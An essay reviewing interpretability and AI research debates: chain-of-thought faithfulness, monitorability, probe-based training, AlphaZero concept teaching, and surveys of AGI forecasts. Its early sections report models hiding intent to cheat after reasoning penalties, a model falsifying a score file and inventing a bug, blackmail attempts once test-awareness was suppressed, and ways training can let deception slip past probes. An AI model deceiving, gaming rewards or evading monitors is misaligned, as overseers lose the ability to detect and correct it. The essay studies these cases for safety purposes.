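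*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) measured how often models' chains of thought mention hints that influenced their answers. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions and selected the cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. A chain of thought that mentions a hint is therefore informative, but one that omits it is weak evidence that the model did not use it.

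Circuit tracing revealed one kind of unfaithful reasoning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given a target answer to a problem, the model worked backwards from it and made up an intermediate value that would lead there, while its text looked like an ordinary calculation. The model's account of simple addition can also be wrong, even when it looks honest. To add 36 and 59, the model combines a rough estimate of the total with a separate mechanism that recognises that numbers ending in 6 and 9 give a sum ending in 5. Dehaene and Naccache point out that its verbal explanation of how it adds has little to do with this process.

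Written reasoning should be more reliable when the model cannot do the task without it. The experiment that removed J-space supports this, because mathematics scores fell much less when the model wrote out its steps than when it answered directly. The written steps replaced computation that the model would otherwise have had to do internally. A model that needs to write many steps to carry out a complicated plan therefore has fewer chances to hide it than one that can plan silently.

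Reinforcement learning can weaken this protection. If developers reward only the final result, the model has no direct incentive to disguise its reasoning, though nothing keeps the reasoning readable either. If they also penalise reasoning that looks bad, the model can earn more reward by changing what it writes without changing what it does. In a 2025 experiment on reward hacking, OpenAI researchers penalised a model for stating its intention to cheat, and it eventually cheated without stating it. They advised developers against putting strong pressure on the chain of thought. Indirect pressure, such as a reward for brevity, might have a similar effect by encouraging the model to leave out steps.

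In September 2026, OpenAI said that *monitorability*, or how well an observer can detect misbehavior from a model's reasoning, had fallen in GPT-6 Astra. This is concerning because the model has dangerous cyber capabilities. The decline could mean that training made the written reasoning less candid, or that a more capable model needs to write less of it down. If the second explanation is right, developers will depend more on methods that examine a model's internal computation, such as the Jacobian lens.

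### Oversight and general ability

Anthropic has applied the lens to models it released. In one audit, Claude Opus 4.6 had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that recorded the score. As the model typed the false values, the lens produced "manipulation". In another audit, the model failed to find a bug in some software and invented one. The lens produced "panic" at the point where the model switched from searching to inventing. These readings help an auditor distinguish deliberate deception from an honest mistake, but Gurnee and colleagues present them as case studies and do not estimate how often the lens would raise a false alarm.

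The strongest example is a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, which an ordinary evaluation would have recorded as a perfect score. But it often wrote that the situation was a test, and the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed the directions for these words, the share of runs in which Claude said it was being tested fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail 13 times. Claude still refused in the great majority of runs, usually on ethical grounds, so awareness of the test explains only part of its good behavior.

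The lens also worked on models with known faults. In Anthropic's reward-hacking model, which had learned to cheat on coding tasks, it showed the words "fraud" and "secretly" as the model began an ordinary request to write a credit-card validator. Another model had a hidden aim of exploiting biases in the system that scored its answers. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in its J-space even when the user asked for 17 times 23, and never appeared in a normal version of the model. In both cases the researchers knew what they were looking for. An earlier exercise by Samuel Marks and colleagues was harder because teams had to discover the hidden aim themselves. Three of the four teams succeeded, and the one that failed had access to neither the weights nor the training data. This suggests that deeper access helps auditors, but it does not show how much interpretability helped and how much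 reading the training data did.

Silent misbehavior might also bypass J-space. Claude can continue a Spanish passage without using the "Spanish" direction, and Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it could likewise carry out a well-practiced harmful habit without J-space.

The measured benefits so far are for oversight and conduct, not for general ability. Gurnee and colleagues used their findings to train Claude Haiku 4.5 to describe relevant ethical principles if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. Its behavior improved even when nobody interrupted, but better behavior does not mean the model is better at unfamiliar tasks. The swaps and removals mostly redirect or damage abilities that Claude already has. Circuit tracing could still help developers find out why a model fails at certain tasks, such as three-step questions, and design better training for them. To show that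 tracing helped, they would have to compare the resulting model with one that another team had improved using only its test scores.

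## Teaching AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters

Explaining a network can also give people new abilities. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) extracted chess ideas from AlphaZero's network and taught them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Afterwards, all four found AlphaZero's moves more often. Other researchers have since used findings about a network's internals to train that network, which is more controversial.

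### Finding a concept without a name

AlphaZero learned chess without human games, yet McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many human chess concepts in its network. They were looking for concepts that already had names, whereas Schut and colleagues wanted concepts that human players lack, so they had no labelled examples to start from.

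They used the preferences of AlphaZero's search instead. The idea behind a choice of move should be more strongly present in the network's state along the chosen line of play than along the rejected ones. Schut and colleagues represent a concept as a direction v in that state, and look for the v that minimises

|v₁| + |v₂| + … such that v · z⁺ is higher than v · z⁻ at every step

where z⁺ is the list of activations in one layer along the chosen line and z⁻ is the list along a rejected line. Minimising the sum sets most of the entries in v to zero, so the concept depends on as few neurons as possible.

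Suppose a layer has three neurons. Over two steps, the chosen line produces (2, 5, 1) and (3, 4, 1), and the rejected line produces (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 0). The direction (0, 1, 0) selects the second neuron, which is higher for the chosen line at both steps (5 against 1, then 4 against 2), so that neuron is enough to tell the lines apart. The actual calculation used layers with 16,384 neurons and compared each chosen line with several rejected ones. The researchers also reversed the inequality to find things that a plan avoids, such as losing a piece.

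To find advanced ideas, the researchers started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 rating points apart, disagreed about the best move. They also compared the network's activations on AlphaZero's games with those on grandmasters' games. In one late layer, the activations spanned 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for the human games, which suggests that AlphaZero's play contains patterns absent from human play.

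Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found something similar in a different chess network. They could read human concepts from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50% to 65%. However, the lower accuracy does not prove that the deeper layers contain better ideas, because they may have discarded information the network no longer uses.

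### Teachable and new

Most of the directions were useless for teaching, so Schut and colleagues filtered them. For each concept, they collected *prototypes*, positions in which the same direction separates AlphaZero's chosen line from a worse one. As a student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of these positions. They trained the student to match the final version's move probabilities on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. This stage removed 97.6% of the concepts.

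The next filter tested for novelty. The researchers tried to rebuild each concept's direction from a limited number of directions found in AlphaZero's games, and from the same number found in human games. They kept the concept only if AlphaZero's directions gave the smaller error for every number of directions they tried. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 2% of the original concepts passed both filters. The novelty test somewhat favors AlphaZero because the concepts came from its games.

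One surviving concept involves provoking a small weakness and exploiting it much later. In one position, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good central square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to tempt Black into advancing a pawn, then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later, AlphaZero gave up its queen for a bishop and a knight, normally a bad trade. The trade worked because the pawn's advance had exposed Black's king. Without that advance, White would have been losing. The grandmaster called an idea in another puzzle on this concept "not natural".

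### The grandmasters' scores

Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts in three stages, with four puzzles per concept at each stage. The players first solved puzzles without help, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred continuations, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
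|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12 that looks too small. Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, and changes that vary this much imply a standard error of at least 0.32. As a rough check, if the ten scores that changed had each been equally likely to rise or fall, at least eight would have risen about 5% of the time. The improvement is probably real, but the evidence against luck is weaker than the reported standard error implies.

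The study had no control group, so even a real improvement might not have come from the concepts. The players may have learned that the answers tended to be surprising and started looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but think it less likely with players who routinely look for such moves. The researchers chose at random which puzzles came first, which prevents deliberate bias but could still have made one small set easier than another. The player who began with no correct answers also had the most room to improve through luck.

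The grandmaster study had no control group that studied AlphaZero's solutions to positions with no concept in common. The researchers did make this comparison with the student networks, which improved more when trained on a concept's prototypes than on random positions. They call the grandmaster result a proof of concept and recommend a larger study. They measured the players' agreement with AlphaZero, not whether they went on to win more games.

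The work also explained AlphaZero's concepts only in a narrow sense. The players saw moves but no description of the idea behind them, and the researchers struggled to put the concepts into words. Examining the network helped the researchers choose good examples, but the grandmasters relied on their own expertise to learn from them, so a beginner would probably learn little from the same positions.

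### Using explanations to improve the machine

The student networks show that this kind of analysis can help a machine learn. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student matched AlphaZero's moves on unseen examples as well as it would have after 10,000 to 250,000 more rounds of self-play training. But the answers came from the final AlphaZero, which had to be trained first, so this is a faster way to copy its skill rather than exceed it.

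An interpretability finding has also influenced the design of a new architecture. Researchers studying language models discovered *induction heads*, parts of the attention mechanism that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict whatever followed it. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Dalloway", an induction head helps the model write "Dalloway" the next time it reaches "Mrs". State space models, which compress earlier text into a fixed-size summary, were poor at this kind of recall. In December 2022, the designers of H3 ("Hungry Hungry Hippos") modified a state space model to improve its recall. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* describes H3 as inspired by interpretability and able to handle longer texts than conventional language models.

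The most detailed recent case is *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire. It describes using probes to train Google's Gemma 3 to make fewer false statements. Facts about history or medicine have no easy automatic check like the ones DeepSeek used for mathematics. But a model's internal state often contains information about whether a claim is true, even when the model does not use it.

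Prasad and colleagues had a larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check claims in Gemma's answers by searching the web, then trained probes to predict its verdicts. One probe locates factual claims and another estimates whether each is false. When a claim looks false, Gemma has to keep, withdraw or correct it. Two more probes score the withdrawals and corrections, and those scores provide most of the reward for reinforcement learning. For the first 300 training steps, computing the rewards cost $3,818. Prasad and colleagues estimate that using Gemini with web search would have cost $344,064.

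The complete system reduced false statements by 58%, but reinforcement learning accounts for only part of this. The trained model alone made 10% fewer false statements. Inserting corrections while the model was still writing made the rest of its answer more accurate, which contributed another 35 percentage points. Correcting or withdrawing claims contributed the remaining 13. The untrained model made roughly 30% fewer false statements when it used the same monitoring and inserted its own corrections.

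The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before training, so it did not get its 10% by saying less. Its scores on ten standard tests mostly stayed within a point of the original's, though it lost two points on MMLU. The probes caught only 56% of the false claims, and the model dealt properly with only 58% of those. Gemini supplied the training labels and graded the final results, so the model may partly have learned to produce answers that Gemini scores well, although the researchers also checked samples by hand.

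A much smaller experiment shows that a probe can work well and still make a bad reward. *Mechanistic interpretability as reward signal for RL* describes training a model with 4 billion weights on 500 school mathematics problems. With a reward based on sparse features, the units that circuit tracing also uses, the model reached 74% accuracy by step 40 and finished at 76%. Ordinary training ended at 74% after 100 steps. The write-up calls the sparse-feature reward 2.5 times faster, but ordinary training had already reached 76% at step 80. A reward based on a single internal direction left the model 11 points below the sparse-feature version, even though that direction had correlated with correct answers before training. With only 100 test problems, the two-point difference means little, but the 11-point gap is harder to dismiss.

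### The dispute over training on probes

Thomas McGrath, Goodfire's chief scientist and a co-author of the chess study, argues for such training in Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. He complains that developers cannot choose what a model learns from its training data. If they train it on mathematics solutions written in pirate slang, it learns both the mathematics and the slang. He wants to use interpretability to break each weight update into parts that people can name, so that developers can keep the mathematics and drop the slang. He also thinks written feedback could then guide training much more precisely than a single reward can. Most of this is still a plan, and Goodfire has a large stake in its success. The Cognitive Revolution's *Don't Fight Backprop* reports that the company raised $150 million at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

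Critics worry that the training will ruin the probes. Suppose a probe detects deception from one internal direction, and developers adjust the model's weights to lower the probe's reading. The model could become more honest, or it could start to represent deception along a direction the probe doesn't read. Both changes lower the reading, but only the first makes the model safer. Satya Benson argues in *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability* (2026) that optimization pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares this to natural selection. Each round of training removes the bad behavior the tools can detect, so whatever remains is increasingly hard to detect.

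McGrath agrees that the simplest version fails in this way. Prasad and colleagues tried to avoid this by running their reward probes on a frozen copy of the original Gemma as it read the trained model's text. The trained model could then raise its reward only by writing different text, not by rearranging its internal state. In *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, Steven Byrnes makes a similar point about designs in which a probe affects the reward but the reward does not directly change the part of the system that the probe reads. He adds that things can still go wrong indirectly. For example, the trained model might learn to write false corrections that fool the frozen copy.

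Prasad and colleagues tested whether their reward probes still worked on the trained model. They had the model write 32 possible corrections for each suspect claim and used the probes to pick the best. The probes chose about equally well whether they read the frozen copy or the trained model, which is good evidence that this training did not make the probes less reliable. But the comparison came from a single training run of 360 steps, and it tested how well the probes rank corrections, not whether they can detect that a model is hiding something. Prasad and colleagues concede that more training could change the result.

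Even if a probe still works after developers train on it, they lose an independent check, much as a teacher learns less from an exam whose questions the students have practised. McGrath suggests training with one set of interpretability tools and testing with another. This would work well if the tools fail for different reasons, but a change in the model's internal state might make both give wrong results. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* proposes testing a version of the model from before such training, and trusting the new version no more than the old one. That would preserve the check on the old version but could miss faults the new training introduced.

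### Whether interpretability speeds up AI progress

Some safety researchers worry more broadly that understanding networks will help developers build more powerful ones before anyone can control them. The best argument for this is that engineers improve a machine faster when they can see why it fails. H3 shows that a finding about one kind of model can guide the design of another, and researchers cannot choose who uses their published work. Goodfire itself expects "a dramatically better return to scale" from using interpretability in training. A discovery that accelerated AI and interpretability equally would also not ease Amodei's worry that the tools will come too late.

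The usual reply is that interpretability has hardly led to better models. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* says that researchers have credited interpretability with several advances, but none that they know of contributed to the best models. A commenter on *A rocket interpretability analogy* says that interpretability has made no major contribution that would not have happened anyway. Hand-designed structure also tends to lose its advantage as developers add computing power. Neither comment is a systematic survey. H3 has also had more influence than the reply implies, since Mamba, a widely used architecture from 2023, builds on its design.

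The low number of past successes is only moderately reassuring. The first of these commenters also points out that a single advance could have a very large effect. Another comment on the H3 case argues that interpretability has improved safety just as rarely, so the benefits meant to justify the risk are also mostly unproven. The record also comes largely from researchers who were trying to understand models. Companies such as Goodfire now use interpretability to improve models directly, and a model that makes fewer false statements is both safer and easier to sell.

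## What AI researchers expect, and why they disagree

In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), an academic society, published a survey in which most respondents doubted that scaling up current methods would lead to AGI. The Decoder headlined its report *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, but the survey question referred more vaguely to current methods.

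### The AAAI survey

AAAI (2025) collected 475 responses for its *Presidential Panel on the Future of AI Research*. Respondents were mainly academics (67%), while 19% worked in corporate research and about a fifth were students. Most (76%) said that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

"Current AI approaches" could mean language models, neural networks in general or everything the field was then doing. It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning on a language model counts as scaling, because it uses more computation but also replaces imitation with trial and error. DeepSeek released R1 two months before the report came out, and the report's chapter on reasoning cites it as work that combines reasoning with learning. A respondent who saw R1 that way could, without contradiction, doubt that scaling would lead to AGI and still expect R1's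 successors to reach it.

The number of respondents behind the 76% is also uncertain. Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* gives it as a share of all 475, but respondents chose which topics to answer. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and only 31% answered those on embodied AI, which covers robots and other systems that act in a physical environment. The 76% may likewise come from a smaller group with a particular interest in AGI.

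The panel had more specific doubts. According to The Decoder, its members thought current systems were bad at long-term planning and causal reasoning, couldn't learn continuously and lacked a structured memory of past events. Reinforcement learning might help with planning, and brain-like plasticity with continuous learning, but identifying these weaknesses doesn't show which methods will fix them.

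The survey predates the 2026 systems, including GPT-6 Astra, and their rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3. Henry Kautz, who chaired the panel's chapter on factuality, told Gizmodo in 2025 that most AI researchers underestimated the best systems and that perceptions lagged the technology by a year or two. The phrase "current approaches" would also mean something different if AAAI repeated the question now.

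### What respondents wanted instead

The alternative with the clearest support was symbolic AI, which works with explicit rules and logic. In AAAI's survey, 61.8% of respondents said at least half of a system would have to be symbolic to reach human-level reasoning. But AAAI's figures imply that 37% chose exactly half, which may have been the middle option, and it isn't obvious what half of a system means. For example, a language model could depend entirely on a proof checker for correct answers even if the checker made up only 1% of the system's lines of code.

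Respondents also gave high priority to explanation. About 72% rated explainability and verifiability as very important for reasoning research. For trustworthiness, 77% called new neural network architectures important, while 61% said the same of replacing neural networks with understandable models. However, *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), which analysed 4,260 survey responses from mid-2024, found that only 3.8% of researchers named the black-box problem when asked for the one thing that worried them most.

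The panel's comments on reinforcement learning were mixed. The chapter on embodied AI describes a new emphasis on robots that learn from very large numbers of trials. The chapter on agents says that multi-agent reinforcement learning has become the largest area of its field but seems to lack a clear direction or application.

The AAAI survey gives less indication of what researchers think of neuromorphic computing. In the embodied AI section, 80% of respondents agreed that concepts from psychology, neuroscience or philosophy would be helpful, but AI systems can use those concepts while running on ordinary processors. Two of the three outside contributors to the hardware chapter worked for Nvidia and Google, which design conventional AI chips. They know the subject well, but their employers would lose business if a very different kind of chip took over.

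The Computing Community Consortium, which represents American computing researchers, included neuromorphic AI among six research directions in *Envisioning Possible Futures for AI Research* (2025), along with neuro-symbolic, embodied, multi-agent, human-centered and quantum AI. It said it chose directions that were "possible, though not necessarily likely", so the list isn't a forecast.

No published survey seems to have asked researchers to compare neuromorphic computing, reinforcement learning and explainable AI as routes to AGI. The closest is *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), which asked respondents in 2012 and 2013 which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. More of them chose cognitive science than artificial neural networks. Neural networks have since produced nearly all of the field's progress, so even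 a direct comparison today might not be a good guide. The sample was also unusual because it included people attending conferences on AGI and the philosophy of AI, as well as highly cited researchers.

### Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

In a 2023 survey led by Katja Grace, the median of 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2047. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its own panel of experts in April and May 2026. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports their median year for AGI as 2050 if AGI arrives before 2100, and the median expert gave an 80% chance of arrival by then. Multiplying that 80% by the 50% implied by a median year gives roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, so the date alone overstates the panel's confidence. The survey also used a demanding definition, which required AGI to outperform a professional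 at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

Both surveys put AGI 24 years away, though they were conducted three years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a "moving horizon" bias, in which forecasters place AGI about 15 to 25 years ahead whenever they are asked. The evidence for this bias is limited, and the two surveys used different definitions, so the match may be a coincidence. A more basic problem is that nobody has a track record of predicting AGI, because it has not happened.

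Experts' record on narrower questions suggests that they have been too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute said in 2026 that recent benchmark results indicate the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That is a good reason to expect rapid gains on benchmarks, but it doesn't show how far a high benchmark score is from AGI.

O'Donovan and colleagues object to surveys that treat researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future. They cite a prediction from sociology that the people closest to a technology are more uncertain about it than those one step removed, and the median survey answer hides this uncertainty. They also advise scepticism toward anyone with a financial or political stake. This advice is sensible, but it would exclude many of the people who know most about frontier models.

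### Disagreement over the definition

Some of the variation in forecasts comes from the wording of the question. In Grace's survey, some respondents estimated when machines would do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated when machines could fully automate every *occupation*. The median was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, a gap of 69 years. Since an occupation consists of tasks, the second date should not be much later than the first.

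OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A company that sells automation has good reason to care about that. Chollet's definition measures how efficiently a system learns new skills, which suits a researcher who wants to separate intelligence from practice. Deutsch defines AGI by the ability to create explanations, which excludes a system that does every existing job well but never has a new idea. The same machine could therefore be AGI under one definition but not another, and no experiment could show which definition is right.

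The definition of AGI can have practical consequences. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement with Microsoft, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until an expert panel verified that AGI had arrived, so both companies had a financial interest in how the term was defined.

### Is efficiency part of intelligence?

Supporters of neuromorphic computing often cite the brain's 20 watts as evidence that current AI takes the wrong approach. DeepSeek pretrained the base model for R1 with about 2.7 million processor-hours. At 700 watts per processor, that is 1.9 million kilowatt-hours, about as much as 540 brains use in their first 20 years. But DeepSeek can copy the finished model without retraining it, whereas every child has to learn from the beginning. Divided among a million copies, the training energy comes to about two kilowatt-hours each, though running the copies takes additional energy.

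Neither Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence nor Chollet's counts energy efficiency. Katti and colleagues, who work on new electronic devices and so have a professional interest in the case for them, warn that global energy production can't keep up with the demand for computing. If they are right, efficient hardware could determine whether building AGI is feasible, without being part of what makes it intelligent.

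Data efficiency counts under Chollet's definition of intelligence. A person who hears or reads 30,000 words a day would take in about 220 million words by the age of 20, while R1's base model trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That difference might not matter to an engineer who already has the text.

There is also the factual question of whether a shortage of energy or data leads to better algorithms. In a discussion reported by the Computing Community Consortium, a speaker named Mitchell said that neuromorphic work has more to do with hardware than with algorithms, and that nobody will feel pressure to invent efficient algorithms while computing power seems unlimited. She expected robots to create that pressure eventually. Researchers could test a version of this by giving teams different amounts of computing power and comparing how well their systems learn unfamiliar tasks. If the teams with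 the least computing power found methods that also worked better at scale, pursuing efficiency would make systems more capable as well as save resources.

### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) argues that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He means search and learning. He says that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision built their own understanding of the problem into their systems, which helped at first. Progress then slowed, and simpler methods that made better use of growing computing power overtook those systems. AlphaZero's victory over Stockfish fits this pattern well.

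In "The Bitter Lesson", Sutton says he thinks the contents of minds are hopelessly complex, and that designers should build in only the methods that can discover such complexity. This challenges brain-like design, because the brain's structure is another thing that researchers might build in.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who later chaired the AAAI panel's chapter on perceptions of AI, replied within days in *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people still supply much of the design. For example, people designed convolutional networks to apply the same small filter across a whole image, so the networks don't have to learn to recognise a cat separately on the left and on the right. He also argued that relying on computation requires enormous datasets and far more power than a person uses.

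Later work on vision supports both views. In *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), Google researchers compared convolutional networks with transformers, which have much less knowledge of images built in. The convolutional networks did better when trained on about 1.3 million images, but the transformers did better when trained on 300 million. Built-in structure therefore helped when data was scarce and hurt slightly when it was plentiful. A robot that has to learn from a few hundred attempts has little data, while a language model has plenty.

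*A critique of pure learning* (2019), by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador, argues that animals owe most of their behavior to their genes rather than to clever learning, since many can walk or hunt soon after birth. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, which can hold at most 6 billion bits. Listing the brain's 10¹⁴ connections one by one, at about 37 bits each, would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits, over 600,000 times as much. The genome must therefore contain compact rules for wiring the brain, and Zador thinks those rules would be useful for AI.

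Sutton's supporters can reply that evolution is a general search that used an immense amount of computation, so its results don't support designing by hand. The genome's small size also suggests that the brain's built-in structure is fairly simple, and a large enough search might find something equivalent. Claude's workspace may be a modest example of this. Neither Zador's argument nor the No Free Lunch argument shows that the right starting assumptions can only come from the brain.

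Experiments can settle this dispute for one design at a time. Researchers would train a brain-inspired network and a generic one with the same data and computation, then repeat the comparison at several scales. If the brain-inspired network's advantage shrinks as the scale grows, Sutton is right about that design. But the failure of some designs doesn't show that the next one will fail. Professional interests also matter, because academic groups usually can't afford to train frontier models. The Computing Community Consortium (2025) is also asking for work its members can do when it calls for "diversity of paradigms, not just scaling of current ones".

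Sutton doesn't see language models as clear support for the argument of his essay "The Bitter Lesson", because they use enormous amounts of computation but also depend on human knowledge. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025 that he expected systems that learn from experience to overtake them.

### LeCun and the laboratories

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, is the best-known critic of language models as a starting point for general intelligence. In September 2026 he still called them "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*.

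Yann LeCun argues that text alone contains too little information about the physical world. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about 2 megabytes per second through the optic nerves. That is roughly 10¹⁴ bytes, about as much as all the text used to train the largest language models. However, consecutive moments of vision are nearly identical, and people blind from birth develop full human intelligence, so the number of bytes is a poor measure of what a learner needs.

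Another argument is that errors accumulate. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the probability that an answer of n tokens stays correct is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of introducing a fatal error, an answer of 1,000 tokens stays correct 37% of the time. R1 averaged 8,793 tokens on contest mathematics problems, so at that error rate it would have solved about 0.015% of them. It solved 61.8%. Either its fatal errors were much rarer, at about one in 18,000 tokens, or it went back and corrected mistakes, which the calculation does not allow for. Its frequent use of "wait" suggests that it often went back. The argument that errors compound was reasonable when models answered immediately, but it is much weaker against models that check their work.

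LeCun's alternative is a world model that learns from video and other sensory data and predicts an abstract description of what comes next, rather than every pixel. A system could plan with these predictions, much as MuZero does. Dreamer 4's results in Minecraft give the approach some support. The AAAI chapter on embodied AI goes further than LeCun, arguing that passively watching video can't teach an agent how to act either. Dreamer 4 is a partial counterexample because it learned from recordings, though these included some of the players' actions.

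The leading laboratories think they can add what is missing to a language model. OpenAI's Pachocki, for instance, attributes most of the progress to better pretraining. The laboratories' best evidence is that their models keep improving on tasks that critics expected to be difficult, including the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Those games are played on simple grids, though, so success at them is weak evidence that a model could learn to repair a sink.

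A fair experiment would give a world model and a language model the same amount of computing power and test both on unfamiliar physical tasks. The results could settle much of the dispute, but some disagreement over terms would remain. Frontier models already train on images and learn from acting on computers, and if a future system combined a language model with a learned world model, both sides could claim to have been right. Both sides also have money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic earn their revenue from language models, while LeCun left Meta and founded Advanced Machine Intelligence, which develops world models.

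### Understanding before building, or before deploying

According to TechSpot, Stuart Russell, who co-chaired the AAAI panel's chapter on ethics and safety, told New Scientist that investing so much in scaling without a comparable effort to understand the systems had always seemed misplaced to him. He could mean that developers need to understand their systems to reach AGI, or that they should understand them before deploying them.

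The evidence that developers must understand how their models work to reach general intelligence is weak so far. DeepSeek trained R1 to reason without knowing how the network does it, and interpretability research has contributed little to the design of frontier models. Understanding might still become necessary if progress stalls and developers need to know why. An experiment could test this by comparing two teams with the same computing budget, only one of which can examine its model's internals.

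In the AAAI survey, 72.5% of those who answered the reasoning questions said that a process must be able to provide explanations to count as reasoning. By that definition, a network that can't explain its correct answers isn't reasoning, however it produces them. Such a network could still do useful or dangerous things, because the definition only determines what we call reasoning.

The claim about deployment, which Amodei and Rudin make in different forms, has stronger support. Experiments can show how many planted faults auditors find with and without access to a model's internals, but they can't determine how many missed faults are acceptable. Among AAAI's respondents, 77% put an acceptable balance of risks and benefits ahead of the direct pursuit of AGI, but 70% opposed pausing research until safety mechanisms were in place. Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells the models it studies, and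 a rule requiring interpretability testing might suit it better than competitors with smaller research teams. That is a good reason for somebody else to set the standard, though Amodei may still be right about the danger.
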